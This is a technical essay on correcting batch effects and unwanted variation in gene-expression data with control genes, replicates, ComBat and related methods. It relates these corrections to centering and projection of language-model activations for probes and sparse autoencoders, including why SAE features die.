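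Assigning samples to groups at random may not prevent hidden factors from distorting a comparison. In *Unifying and Generalizing Methods for Removing Unwanted Variation Based on Negative Controls*, Gerard and Stephens (2017) randomly split 20 samples into two groups of ten and tested every gene for a difference. No gene had a real difference, yet in all three of their splits the p-values were far from the expected uniform distribution. A hidden factor that is correlated with the split by chance can affect thousands of genes at once.

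### Estimating the nuisance from control genes

In this model, a negative control gene is one whose column of $\beta$ is zero. Common choices are housekeeping genes, which maintain basic functions in every cell, and spike-ins, synthetic RNA that the laboratory adds to each sample in known amounts.

Control genes resolve the ambiguity. Their columns of $\alpha$ form a submatrix $\alpha_c$. Replacing $\beta$ with $\beta - A\alpha$ would give the controls an effect of $-A\alpha_c$, which has to be zero. If $\alpha_c$ has rank $k$, meaning that the controls respond to all $k$ unwanted factors in sufficiently different ways, then $A$ must be zero.

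The original method, RUV-2, has three steps:

1. Keep only the control genes, for which the model reduces to $Y_c = W\alpha_c + \varepsilon_c$.
2. Estimate $W$ by factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden variables that explain most of the variation. One way is to compute the singular value decomposition $Y_c = U\Lambda V^\top$ and keep the $k$ largest singular values, so that $\hat{W} = U\Lambda_k$.
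3. Regress every gene on $X$ and $\hat{W}$ together.

The last step gives

$$\hat{\beta} = (X^\top S X)^{-1} X^\top S\, Y, \qquad S = I - \hat{W}(\hat{W}^\top \hat{W})^{-1}\hat{W}^\top.$$

The matrix $S$ projects out the columns of $\hat{W}$. These columns are directions in the space of samples, whereas the projections in the previous section removed directions in the space of activation entries.

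In an example without noise, two samples come from women and two from men, so $x = (0, 0, 1, 1)$. A second laboratory processed one of the women's samples and both of the men's, so $w = (0, 1, 1, 1)$. A gene with a sex effect of 1 and a laboratory effect of 3 has measurements $(0, 3, 4, 4)$, and its averages for men and women differ by 2.5. A control gene with a laboratory effect of 2 has measurements $(0, 2, 2, 2)$. Regressing the first gene on $x$ and the control gene gives coefficients of 1 and 1.5, so the coefficient on $x$ equals the true sex effect.

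If the researcher doesn't know $x$ and projects out the control's pattern instead of running the regression, the gene becomes $(0, -0.67, 0.33, 0.33)$. The difference between men and women is now 0.67, so a third of the true effect is gone. This shortcut is called naive RUV-2. Anyone who cleans a dataset before deciding what to look for has the same problem, because they don't know $x$ either.

### Known batches and surrogate variables

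ComBat, another widely used method, dates from 2007 and needs a label for each sample's batch. It estimates how much each batch shifts and stretches each gene's measurements, steadies these estimates by pooling information across genes, and reverses the changes. It cannot remove an unrecorded factor. *Removing Unwanted Variation from High-throughput Omic Data* (Speed, Gagnon-Bartsch and Jacob, 2013) gives an example in which six sites each measured the same two RNA samples five times. The main unwanted factor differed between sites, but at one site it also varied from array to array, and a site label would have missed that variation.

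Surrogate variable analysis (SVA), which Jeffrey Leek and John Storey introduced in 2007, requires $X$ but not batch labels or controls. The software guide by Leek, Johnson and colleagues (2011) describes surrogate variables as covariates constructed directly from the data. In expression studies, principal components usually contain the signal as well, so SVA uses an iterative algorithm designed to keep the factor of interest out of the estimated factors. A common version gives the most weight to genes that seem to be affected by hidden factors but not by $X$, which amounts to choosing control genes from the data.

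Speed and colleagues compared these methods on 84 brain samples from five men and five women, measured in three laboratories. They counted how many of the 40 top-ranked genes were on the sex chromosomes, where most real differences between the sexes should be. About 4% of all genes are on these chromosomes, so chance would put one or two in the top 40.

| Method | Raw data | After standard preprocessing |
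|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 7 | 13 |
| SVA | 6 | 17 |
| ComBat | 14 | 17 |
| RUV-2 | 22 | 20 |

RUV-2 came first in both columns, but its lead was small after preprocessing, and its inventors ran the comparison. The 799 housekeeping genes among their controls were also imperfect, since about 3% lay on the sex chromosomes.

### Replicate samples

Controls can also be samples. If a laboratory measures the same tissue twice under different conditions, the factor of interest is the same both times and drops out of the difference. For a set of such differences, the model becomes $Y_d = W_d\,\alpha + \varepsilon_d$. Risso, Ngai and colleagues (2014), in *Normalization of RNA-seq data using factor analysis of control genes or samples*, build a method called RUVs on this idea. A singular value decomposition of the differences gives $\hat{\alpha}$, the directions in gene space along which the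 nuisance acts. Regressing the control genes of every sample on the matching part of $\hat{\alpha}$ then shows how much of each factor the sample contains:

$$\hat{W} = Y_c\,\hat{\alpha}_c^\top(\hat{\alpha}_c\hat{\alpha}_c^\top)^{-1}.$$

The researcher can subtract $\hat{W}\hat{\alpha}$ from the data or include $\hat{W}$ in a regression. *A new normalization for Nanostring nCounter gene expression data* describes RUV-III, a later method that also combines replicates with control genes. Risso and colleagues offer two further variants for RNA-seq, which measures expression by counting RNA fragments. RUVg adapts RUV-2 to counts, and RUVr runs the factor analysis on the residuals from regressing each gene's expression on $X$.

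A simpler approach uses a reference sample without factor analysis. In *Correcting batch effects in large-scale multiomics studies*, each batch contains three replicates of one reference sample. The method centers each batch on its own reference by subtracting the mean of these replicates from every other sample in the batch.

### When the factor of interest is unknown

Jacob and colleagues study the case in which the researcher observes neither $X$ nor $W$, perhaps because she wants to look for unknown groups of patients. She can still estimate $\hat{W}$ from control genes, but she has no $X$ to protect in the regression. Their remedy is to remove only part of the variation along $\hat{W}$, by choosing $\alpha$ to minimise

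$$\|Y - \hat{W}\alpha\|^2 + \nu\|\alpha\|^2.$$

This removes a fraction $\lambda_i^2/(\lambda_i^2 + \nu)$ of the variation along a factor with singular value $\lambda_i$. Naive RUV-2 is the case $\nu = 0$, which removes all of it. A positive $\nu$ leaves more of the variation along weaker factors, much as the constant $\varepsilon$ does in whitening.

The simulated data for testing the methods had 100 samples, 10,000 genes and 100 true control genes, plus ten samples with two replicates each. An error of 0 means that a method removed only the nuisance. "Poor controls" means that the control set was every gene except the true controls.

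| Method | Signal and nuisance unrelated | Strongly correlated | Identical |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| ComBat | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Naive RUV-2 | 0.17 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Naive RUV-2, poor controls | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Partial removal | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Partial removal, poor controls | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Replicates | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Replicates, poor controls | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

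Naive RUV-2 beats every other method in the table when the controls are good and the nuisance variation is unrelated to the factor of interest. But it is fragile, and with poor controls it does worse than no correction. Correction using replicates never reaches naive RUV-2's best score, but confounding and poor control genes don't hurt it much.

Jacob and colleagues also tried alternating between estimating the signal and estimating the nuisance. They removed the current estimate of the nuisance, fitted the remainder with sparse dictionary learning, and used the result to improve the nuisance estimate. On the brain samples, this separated samples from men and women better than a single pass did, except when the replicate-based method used only a few genes. Sparse dictionary learning is closely related to the SAE, but in their version each gene responds to only a few factors, whereas in an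 SAE each input activates only a few features.

### Three premises

All methods that use control genes rely on three premises:

1. The factor of interest does not affect the controls.
2. Every unwanted factor that affects the other genes also affects the controls.
3. The number of factors removed, $k$, is large enough to cover the nuisance and small enough to spare the signal.

If the factor of interest affects the controls, it ends up in $\hat{W}$, and the correction treats signal as nuisance. Risso and colleagues ran into this problem with a benchmark that compares RNA from the human brain with a commercial reference RNA pooled from human cell lines. As controls, they used all genes except the 5,000 that differed most between the two. The two kinds of RNA differ so much that the first estimated factor was still the biological difference. They dropped that factor and kept the next six, which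 they could do only because they knew what the difference should look like.

Spike-ins are an example of controls that miss part of the nuisance variation. They can detect many laboratory problems, but they don't come from the patient, so they contain no trace of the patient's ancestry. Gerard and Stephens accordingly list spike-ins as controls for technical factors only, and housekeeping genes as controls for both technical and biological factors. In the model, the row of $\alpha_c$ for ancestry is zero, so factor analysis on spike-ins cannot detect ancestry.

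The premise allows the nuisance to affect controls and other genes by different amounts. In the example with four samples, the laboratory effect was 2 for the control and 3 for the other gene, and the regression accounted for the difference. Subtracting the control directly would have left $(0, 1, 2, 2)$ and given an estimated sex effect of 1.5. Risso and colleagues found that methods which assume equal effects gave poor results with real spike-ins, while RUVg gave reasonable ones.

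The chosen $k$ can be too small or too large. In a study of memory in mice, SVA's default setting found one factor, which was too few to make samples from the same treatment cluster together, while five factors worked. On the 84 brain samples, Jacob and colleagues got useful results from naive RUV-2 with $k = 20$, but with $k = 40$ the clusters had almost nothing to do with sex (an error of 0.99, where 1 means no relation). This is not surprising, since removing 40 of 84 dimensions would remove almost half of even a random pattern across samples. *Removing unwanted variation from large-scale RNA sequencing data with PRPS* reports that RUV-III is usually, but not always, robust to overestimating $k$.

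Even good controls can fail when the batch matches the treatment exactly. Suppose that one laboratory processed all the women and another all the men, so that $w = x$. A gene that measures $(0, 0, 4, 4)$ could have a sex effect of 1 and a laboratory effect of 3, or a sex effect of 0 and a laboratory effect of 4. The control gene does not help because its laboratory effect may differ from this gene's. Risso and colleagues suggest that RUVg should still work when all treated samples are in one batch, provided that the control genes are reliable. This seems too optimistic when the match is exact and there is no other way to determine the batch's effect on each gene. Replicates can solve the problem if the laboratories exchange some samples, because the same person then appears in both batches.

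### How much the choice of controls matters

Peixoto, Risso and colleagues (2015) studied memory in mice in *How data analysis affects power, reproducibility and biological insight of RNA-seq studies*. They first reanalysed eight RNA-seq datasets from the mouse hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory. After standard normalization, the samples in most datasets did not group by treatment.

They then examined mice that had learned to associate a place with an electric shock. As controls, they chose 625 genes with a p-value above 0.8 in every comparison in a separate dataset on the same kind of learning. A high p-value does not prove that a gene is unaffected, but using separate data avoids choosing controls based on noise in the experiment they will correct. With these genes, replicates and $k = 5$, the number of genes detected as differing between trained and untrained mice rose from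 34 to 403. The share of previously validated genes that were detected rose from 60% to 94%.

Peixoto and colleagues report similar results whether they used only the control genes or used replicates and treated all genes as controls. The second approach also improved the grouping in the other datasets, for which they had no list of controls. They caution that this approach requires proper randomization, works less well when the treatment affects a large share of genes, and fails when treatment and batch coincide. They still prefer control genes from independent data.

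This robustness probably comes from the replicates. Risso and colleagues describe RUV-2 as quite sensitive to the choice of control genes, and the simulation above showed the same sensitivity. Much of the evidence from the mice also consists of plots that look better after correction, and two of the authors helped to develop RUV. The results for the validated genes are stronger evidence. Gerstner, Koberstein and colleagues (2016) found an even larger improvement in detecting known genes in a study of sleep in mice, *Removal of unwanted variation reveals novel patterns of gene expression linked to…*. Before correction, the measuring platform accounted for 64% of the variance and the laboratory for 16%. The analysis detected none of the genes known to respond to sleep loss before correction and all of them afterward. Such a test can show that the signal survived, but not how many of the other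 detections are false.

The RUV-III paper accepts a set of genes as controls if using them helps remove unwanted variation according to several measures, even if the genes are not ideal controls. This is sensible when some of those measures track the signal, because a correction that deletes everything would score perfectly on measures that track only the nuisance.

### From genes and samples to dimensions and prompts

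The model carries over to activations with few changes. Each row of $Y$ is now one token, or one prompt if the researcher averages over its tokens, and each column is one entry of the activation. After centering, the sum of directions for the sad letters matches the model term by term:

| Genomics | Activations |
|---|---|
| Sample | Token or prompt |
| Gene | Entry (dimension) of the activation |
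| Factor of interest, $X$ | How sad each letter is |
| Its effect on each gene, $\beta$ | The direction $u_{\text{sad}}$ |
| Unwanted factor, $W$ | How long each letter is |
| Its effect on each gene, $\alpha$ | The direction $u_{\text{length}}$ |
| Control gene | An entry that sadness does not affect |
| Control sample | An emotionally neutral letter |
| Replicates | The same letter at two lengths |

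Control genes are the part of the method that is hardest to apply to activations. A geneticist knows a lot about a gene before the experiment starts, including its function and its chromosome. Similarly, Speed and colleagues mention a 2007 method for brain scans that estimates the nuisance from white matter and the fluid around the brain, where anatomy gives little reason to expect the signal. But nothing is known in advance about entry 317 of an activation, and a concept's direction usually has some weight on most entries. The researcher could rotate the space and use directions perpendicular to $u_{\text{sad}}$ as controls, but she would need to know $u_{\text{sad}}$ first, so this approach can't be used for an SAE that is supposed to find unknown concepts.

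Control samples are much easier to find. If the neutral letters all have the same mood, sadness disappears when the researcher subtracts their mean, and their main directions of variation give $\hat{\alpha}$. Without control genes, she can use every entry in the regression for $\hat{W}$, as Peixoto and colleagues did with every gene. The corrected data are then

$$Y - \hat{W}\hat{\alpha} = Y\big(I - \hat{\alpha}^\top(\hat{\alpha}\hat{\alpha}^\top)^{-1}\hat{\alpha}\big),$$

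which is the same as projecting out the main directions of the neutral letters. So the projection that Sofroniew's team applied to emotion vectors is, in effect, RUVs with neutral texts in place of replicate differences and every dimension as a control.

The evidence from genomics may not transfer to language models. In the simulation by Jacob and colleagues, the effects on the 10,000 genes were random, so the signal and nuisance directions were almost perpendicular (a typical cosine is 0.01). Using all genes as controls therefore removed very little of the signal. Concepts in a language model can be much closer together, and then an equivalent of good control genes would be valuable, because it would make it possible to measure a nuisance such as length without also picking up a signal such as sadness.

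With small changes, the premises apply to control samples. The neutral letters must not vary in mood, and they must vary in length at least as much as the sad ones, in similar kinds of text. If the model represents length on a curve, one direction will not be enough, so $k$ has to be larger. Donhauser's untreated cells are also control samples, since no gene is switched off in any of them but they still vary in other ways.

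Replicates need more care with language models than in a laboratory. RUVs uses the differences between repeated measurements of the same tissue, where the biology is fixed but the conditions change. Running the same prompt through a model twice gives essentially the same activations, so the researcher has to create variation by rewriting the text. If she stretches a sad letter to twice its length, she may dilute the sadness, and the difference between the two versions' activations will then contain some of $u_{\text{sad}}$. Someone therefore has to check that both versions are equally sad, for example by asking readers who do not know which is the original.

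## How correction fails: confounded controls and overcorrection

A confounded control is a supposed negative control that varies with the factor of interest. Overcorrection means removing part of the signal along with the nuisance variation. A confounded control often leads to overcorrection, but it can also create spurious differences. Methods that use no controls can still overcorrect.

Housekeeping genes can cause both kinds of error at once. *SARS-CoV-2 nonstructural protein 1 suppresses host transcription by reducing RNA polymerase II levels* (2025) reports that the viral protein NSP1 reduces the RNA from *GAPDH* and *ACTB*, two genes that laboratories often treat as constant. Suppose NSP1 halves the RNA from most genes, including *GAPDH*. If a researcher divides every measurement by *GAPDH*, the drop disappears from the data, and a gene that NSP1 does not affect seems to double. The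 team normalized with spike-ins instead.

### Controls that track the signal

Spike-ins can become confounded during analysis, even though cells cannot change how much spike-in RNA a laboratory adds. This happened in a yeast experiment in *A complete statistical model for calibration of RNA-seq counts using external spike-ins* (Athanasiadou, Neymotin and colleagues, 2019). The team grew three yeast cultures at each of three rates, took ten million cells from each culture and added the same amounts of 92 synthetic RNAs to each sample. Faster-growing yeast has more RNA per cell. Among the transcripts that increased with growth, a typical one was 2.7 times as abundant at the highest rate as at the lowest.

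The team then analyzed the data as someone would who did not expect such a general increase. They first applied median normalization, which rescales each sample so that the typical gene stays at the same level. Between the lowest and highest growth rates, 1,118 transcripts differed at a false discovery rate of 0.01, meaning that about 1% of the detections should be false. After they ran RUVg to remove one unwanted factor, using the spike-ins as control genes, only 44 transcripts remained.

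The normalization had spoiled the controls. If the typical gene has 2.7 times as much RNA in fast-growing yeast, median normalization divides that sample by about 2.7, and a spike-in that should measure 100 in both samples falls to 37 in one of them. The spike-ins then track growth rate, and so does the factor that RUVg estimates from them. Let $r$ be the correlation between growth rate $x$ and the estimated factor, both centered. In an ordinary regression that includes both, the estimated effect of growth on a gene has variance

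$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\|x\|^2\,(1 - r^2)},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. At $r = 0.95$ this is about ten times the variance without the extra factor, so many real effects become undetectable. The diagnostic plots gave mixed signals. After RUVg the samples' distributions looked more alike, which analysts usually take as a good sign, but the samples no longer grouped as clearly by growth rate.

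Spike-ins are still worth using despite this failure. *Assessing the reliability of spike-in normalization for analyses of single-cell RNA sequencing data* concludes that scaling by spike-ins is reliable enough for routine use. Athanasiadou and colleagues also scale by spike-ins in their method, before any other normalization, which preserves the general increase. The method is useful but inexact. In a test on two sets of samples that should have matched, its estimates differed by a factor of 1.2 on average.

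The same mistake could happen with activations. Suppose the researcher scales every activation to unit length. In sad letters, a strong sadness component then shrinks the components along all other directions, so even a direction that sadness does not otherwise affect stops being a valid control. The texts can also cause the problem, for example if the longer "neutral" letters are a little gloomier than the short ones.

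### Batches that coincide with the condition

*Risk-conscious correction of batch effects* describes an extreme but not uncommon design with four treatments and four processing batches, where each batch contains only one treatment. The data then determine only the sum of the treatment effect and the batch effect. Without correction, every batch difference counts as a treatment difference, but subtracting each batch's mean removes the treatment differences too. Batch differences are typically larger than treatment differences, so false positives tend to rank highest by effect size in uncorrected data. A researcher who follows up only the top genes may miss the genes that the treatment does affect.

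No method can solve this from the measurements alone. Peixoto and colleagues point out that replicates do not help if a laboratory prepares all its knock-out mice (mice with a disabled gene) on one day and all its normal mice on another. Replicates within each group share the same day, so they contain no information about the day's effect.

The missing information has to come from the experiment, for example from a shared reference sample in every batch, as in *Correcting batch effects in large-scale multiomics studies*. Suppose a gene measures 0 in every woman and 4 in every man, and the reference sample measures 0 in the women's laboratory and 3 in the men's. Subtracting the reference leaves a sex difference of 1. This works only if each laboratory shifts the reference and the patients' samples equally. If the men's laboratory raises the patients' measurements by 3 but the reference by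 only 2, the subtraction leaves a sex difference of 2, twice the true value.

With activations, a control set in a different template would have this effect. If all the sad letters are plain text and all the neutral ones are chat transcripts, the difference between their mean activations includes the difference between the formats. Collecting more letters of the same two kinds won't separate the effect of sadness from the effect of format.

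### Exaggerated confidence after two-step correction

Many real designs fall between perfect balance and complete overlap. Researchers often handle them by removing the batch effects and then testing the cleaned data as if there had never been any batches. Nygaard, Rødland and Hovig (2015), in *Methods that remove batch effects while retaining group differences…*, show that this can go wrong even when the corrected group difference is right on average.

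Suppose two batches each contain six samples from groups A and B. Batch 1 has one sample from A and five from B, and batch 2 has five from A and one from B. Subtracting each batch's mean overcorrects, because the batch means differ partly due to the groups. If A exceeds B by $\Delta$, this difference adds $\Delta/6$ to the mean of batch 1 and $5\Delta/6$ to the mean of batch 2, and subtracting the batch means reduces the measured difference between A and B to $5\Delta/9$.

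To prevent this, ComBat and similar tools let the user specify the group difference as one to preserve. They estimate the group and batch effects together and subtract only the batch effects. In this design, the estimated group difference is the average of the differences within the two batches. The difference between one sample and the mean of five has variance $\sigma^2(1 + 1/5) = 1.2\sigma^2$, so the average of two such differences has variance $0.6\sigma^2$. This is 1.8 times the variance that an analyst would calculate by ignoring the batches and comparing six samples with six, which is $\sigma^2(1/6 + 1/6) \approx 0.33\sigma^2$.

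For any number of batches, with $n_{iA}$ and $n_{iB}$ samples in batch $i$ and $n_A$ and $n_B$ in total, Nygaard and colleagues define

$$\nu = \sum_i \frac{1}{1/n_{iA} + 1/n_{iB}}, \qquad \nu_0 = \frac{1}{1/n_A + 1/n_B}.$$

The true variance is $\sigma^2/\nu$, while the two-step analysis assumes $\sigma^2/\nu_0$. In the example, $\nu = 5/3$ and $\nu_0 = 3$. If batch and group coincide completely, $\nu$ is zero and the true variance is infinite.

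Suppose that $\sigma$ is known and the estimated difference is $1.2\sigma$. The two-step test gives a p-value of about 0.04, but the correct p-value is about 0.12. For a gene with no real difference, the two-step test gives a p-value below 0.05 about 14% of the time. The relative error is larger at stricter thresholds. The test gives a p-value below 0.001 about 1.4% of the time, so 20,000 unaffected genes would produce about 280 false positives instead of 20.

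The extra false positives come from errors in the estimated batch effects. The correction adds the same error to every sample in a batch, and because group A is mostly in batch 2, the shared error looks like a group difference. Increasing the sample size does not help if the proportions of each group in each batch stay the same. Nygaard and colleagues saw the problem persist in simulations with 12, 120 and 1,200 samples.

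They also reanalysed a comparison of a multiple sclerosis drug with a generic version, in which several batches contained only one of the two. After ComBat, 2,011 genes differed at a false discovery rate of 5%. When the team left the data uncorrected and put the batch into the same linear model as the drug, only 11 did. (The original study had processed the measurements differently, so its own results are not directly comparable.)

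In a dataset that ComBat's inventors had used to demonstrate it, the same change cut the number of detections from 1,003 to 377. Imbalance probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because $\nu_0/\nu$ is only about 1.06 for these three batches, which held 6 treated and 2 control samples, 3 treated and 4 control, and 9 treated and 6 control. ComBat also rescales the variance of each batch, which can distort a later test.

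*Overcoming the impacts of two-step batch effect correction…* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), co-written by one of ComBat's inventors, confirms the problem and tests several remedies. The team simulated 20,000 genes, 2,000 of them with real differences, using the design of a bladder cancer study. That study's five batches had the following numbers of cancer and control samples, respectively: 11 and 0, 14 and 4, 0 and 4, 0 and 5, and 15 and 4. For batches that differ slightly in both mean and variance, the table gives the share of genes with no real difference that had a p-value below 0.05, which should be 5%.

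| Method | Unbalanced design | Balanced design |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 33.3% | 0.9% |
| ComBat, then a test that ignores batches | 18.3% | 6.8% |
| Batch in the same model as the test | 5.1% | 4.8% |
| ComBat, then a test that allows for correlated samples | 4.8% | 4.0% |

In the unbalanced design, the team detected 3,264 genes after ComBat correction at a nominal false discovery rate of 5%, but 1,286 of them (39%) were false positives. Skipping the correction was even worse. Modelling the batch in the same step as the test solved the problem here, but when the batches differed strongly in variance, this method's false positive rate rose to about 8% and it missed about a tenth of the real differences. Li and colleagues also argue that a single model is hard to apply consistently when a project involves several kinds of analysis.

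Their own remedy calculates the correlations that ComBat creates between samples and uses them in the test. This works well when the batches have similar variances, but otherwise the test becomes too conservative. A balanced design is better, and Nygaard and colleagues recommend it above all else.

A researcher could in principle create the same false confidence with activations. Suppose most of her sad letters come from one website and most of her neutral ones from another, and she subtracts the estimated effect of the website while preserving mood. The errors in that estimate, spread over thousands of activation entries, now mark which website each letter came from, so a probe for sadness might beat chance even if the model did not represent mood. Testing the probe on held-out letters would not reveal this if those letters had gone through the same correction.

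### Normalization that hides a global shift

Median normalization implicitly uses the majority of genes as controls, which is reasonable as long as their expression stays the same. In 2012, Lovén and colleagues found an exception in cells that overexpress the cancer gene *c-Myc*, where about 90% of transcripts increased. *The Influence of the Global Gene Expression Shift on Downstream Analyses* describes their data from two samples with low levels of c-Myc and two with high levels. Each sample included spike-ins to mark the number of cells. Measured against the spike-ins, expression per cell was about two to three times as high in the high-level samples.

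Suppose a cell has ten genes with 100 RNA molecules each, and c-Myc raises nine of them to 250. Median normalization divides every count by 2.5. The nine genes now seem unchanged, and the tenth, which c-Myc did not affect, seems to fall by 60%.

The yeast experiment shows this effect across thousands of genes. Of the 1,118 transcripts that differed after median normalization, 566 seemed to rise with growth and 552 to fall. When Athanasiadou and colleagues calibrated with spike-ins instead, 4,200 of 7,468 transcripts depended on growth rate, and 95% of them rose. That analysis used all three growth rates, so the totals are not strictly comparable, but the balance of rising and falling transcripts is clearly different. The spike-in result is more believable because earlier studies had found that total RNA increases with growth. The normalized data alone would have given little reason for suspicion,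 since the samples formed three neat groups, one for each growth rate.

The review *20 years of stemness* (2025) notes that researchers still use normalization methods that mask such shifts. They can preserve the shifts by processing equal numbers of cells and adding equal amounts of synthetic RNA to each sample. The older assumption protected against technical artifacts and helped researchers find transcripts specific to one cell type. Someone who only wants to know how a cell divides its RNA among its genes may be right to remove a global shift, but removing it is overcorrection when the total amount of RNA is part of the question.

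The same thing can happen with activations. If fine-tuning makes a model gloomier on every prompt, a researcher who centers each model's activations on their own mean removes the change she is looking for. The few prompts on which fine-tuning had little effect may then look unusually cheerful.

### Forcing batches with different cells to match

Single-cell experiments measure gene expression in thousands of individual cells, and batches often contain different mixtures of cell types. *Joint modeling of cellular heterogeneity and condition effects with scPCA in single-cell RNA-seq* (2026) uses a dataset that shows this problem clearly. One batch contains 5,054 cells from the Jurkat line, another contains 2,859 cells from the 293T line, and a third contains 3,364 cells split equally between the two lines. The gene *CD3D* is active mainly in Jurkat cells. Suppose its expression is 4 in Jurkat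 cells and 0 in 293T cells, there is no batch effect, and an analyst subtracts each batch's mean anyway.

| Batch | Cell line | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jurkat only | Jurkat | 4 | 0 |
| 293T only | 293T | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | Jurkat | 4 | 2 |
| Mixed | 293T | 0 | −2 |

The correction has made two different kinds of cell look identical and given identical Jurkat cells two different values.

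Proteomics, the large-scale measurement of proteins, has the same problem. *Quantitative single-cell proteomics as a tool to characterize cellular hierarchies* describes a normalization method that assumes each protein has the same median across samples. This assumption fails when researchers combine ordinary samples with samples enriched for rare cells. To combine them, the team used Scanorama, which finds the cell types that the datasets share and aligns them.

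McCarter (2026), in *Confounder-Aware Feature Correction for Single-Cell Batch Integration*, takes a more explicit approach with a method called ConDo. It looks for one transformation $g$ of the expression values $x$ that makes two batches match within each cell type $z$:

$$P_1(x \mid z) = P_2\big(g(x) \mid z\big) \quad \text{for every } z.$$

In the Jurkat example, cells of the same type already match, so $g$ can leave them unchanged. On a benchmark of six large datasets, ConDo ranked first on five among methods that return corrected gene expression, counting the better of its two versions for each dataset. Each version alone beat ComBat on four of the six. ConDo also used the cell-type labels, which the benchmark uses in its scoring, while ComBat did not.

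*Benchmarking atlas-level data integration in single-cell genomics* also found a trade-off on complex tasks between removing batch effects and preserving biology. The only two methods that did well across its tasks both used cell-type labels, which protect only the distinctions that someone has already made.

This limitation would be serious for an SAE meant to find unknown concepts. Suppose that half the letters in one collection are sad but only a tenth in another, and that a sad letter measures 10 on the sadness direction and a neutral one 0. If the researcher centers each collection separately, a sad letter measures 5 in the first and 9 in the second. Matching the collections within each mood would avoid the error, but she would need to know to match on mood.

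### Overcorrection in current single-cell methods

Recent studies have found overcorrection in widely used methods. *Toward informed batch correction for single-cell transcriptome integration* (Li, Lücken and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the Human Lung Cell Atlas, which combines 14 datasets. The original studies had identified megakaryocytes and regulatory T cells, but researchers could no longer distinguish them after integration.

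Antonsson and Melsted (2025), in *Batch correction methods used in single-cell RNA sequencing analyses are often poorly calibrated*, tested eight methods on data that needed no correction. They randomly split the cells of a single dataset into two fake batches, applied each correction method, and repeated this 25 times. In one dataset of blood cells, 179 of the 2,000 tested genes differed between two cell types before correction, and more than 800 differed after correction with MNN or Seurat. Only ComBat and Harmony consistently changed the cell clusters less than discarding half the sequencing reads in one batch did. But with ComBat, the number of differing genes in data from the small intestine rose from about 200 to about 1,900 when the test also included the fake batch.

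Antonsson and Melsted recommended only one method, Harmony. It adjusts a compressed representation of the cells without changing the gene counts, and it corrects less where the batches are already well mixed. Antonsson and Melsted advise researchers to use corrected data to group the cells, but to test for differences on the original counts with batch included in the model. Nygaard and colleagues give essentially the same advice for unbalanced designs.

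A method that changed nothing would pass the fake-batch test perfectly, so the test measures only harm. *scCobra allows contrastive cell embedding learning with domain adaptation for single cell data integration and harmonization* (2025) tested whether methods preserve a subtle signal, the difference between ordinary and perturbed CD4+ T cells. Harmony did badly on this test, scoring above 0.35 on a scale where 0 means minimal risk of overcorrection. Seurat also scored above 0.35, while the new method, scCobra, scored 0.038. Scanorama scored 0 but failed to bring together cells of the same type. The team was evaluating its own method, so the ranking deserves some caution.

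These results do not contradict the fake-batch test. Harmony corrects little when batches are well mixed, but a perturbation that occurs mainly in some batches looks much like a batch effect. *Learning interpretable cellular and gene signature embeddings from single-cell transcriptomic data* tested this kind of imbalance by removing the beta cells from all but one batch of pancreas data. The team expected a method that overcorrects to mix the remaining beta cells with other cell types.

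The method in *Recovery of biological signals lost in single-cell batch integration with CellANOVA* (2025) tries to repair such losses with control samples. It uses a pool of controls to estimate the directions along which batches vary, then removes those directions from every cell. According to PyPI's *CellANOVA* page, this preserves biological differences outside the space those directions span. Any part of the signal inside that space is lost, just as projecting out the main directions of neutral letters removes any sadness along them.

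McCarter objects that the analyst has to know in advance which samples lack the differences under study, and that large collections of independent experiments seldom have a common set of controls. The lack of controls is a smaller problem with language models, because a researcher can write as many neutral letters as she needs, though she still has to show that they are neutral.

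## How the subtracted mean decides which features survive

A poor reference distorts the corrected measurements in genomics, and in SAE training it can also stop most of the dictionary from learning anything. Centering alone can cause this, even though it is the mildest of the three operations.

### Why some features never activate

A dead feature is a dictionary feature that never or almost never activates. With identical SAE settings, Simon and colleagues found almost no dead features on GPT-2, but 72% of features were dead on AlphaFold3, a model that predicts protein structures. They attribute the difference to activation entries that have a large, nearly constant value on every input.

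The problem exists before training starts. An SAE's biases usually begin at zero, so the first score of feature $i$ is $w_i \cdot x$, where $w_i$ is that feature's row of the encoder. If $\mu$ is the mean activation, the score splits into two parts:

$$w_i \cdot x = w_i \cdot \mu + w_i \cdot (x - \mu).$$

The term $w_i \cdot \mu$ is the same for every input, so only $w_i \cdot (x - \mu)$ depends on what the input contains. Suppose one entry of $x$ is always about 1,000 and the others vary by about 1. A feature with a weight of 0.01 on that entry starts with a score of about 10. If the weight is −0.01, the score starts at about −10, and hardly any input can raise it above zero.

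A feature can die if its constant is so negative that its score never becomes positive, because the ReLU then always returns zero. In a TopK SAE, a feature with a positive score can also die if features with larger constants take all $k$ places on every input. In both cases the feature's encoder weights receive no gradient, so they cannot turn towards a more useful direction.

Simon and colleagues measure the severity of the offset by

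$$\gamma = \frac{\|\mu\|}{\|\sigma\|},$$

where $\sigma$ is the vector of standard deviations of the $d$ entries. For a random encoder row of unit length, the constant is roughly Gaussian with standard deviation $\|\mu\|/\sqrt{d}$, and the varying part has standard deviation $\|\sigma\|/\sqrt{d}$. The dimension cancels in the ratio, so $\gamma$ is comparable between small and large models.

Over $N$ test inputs, the varying part reaches at most about $C = \Phi^{-1}(1 - 1/N)$ standard deviations, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. For 100,000 inputs $C$ is 4.26. A feature whose constant lies further below zero than that is dead, which gives

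$$P(\text{dead by ReLU}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right).$$

A TopK SAE sets a higher bar. When $\gamma$ is large, nearly the same $k$ of the $n$ features win on every input, so a feature has to come within reach of the $k$-th largest constant. With $t_k = \Phi^{-1}(1 - k/n)$,

$$P(\text{dead by TopK}) \approx \Phi\!\left(t_k - \frac{C}{\gamma}\right).$$

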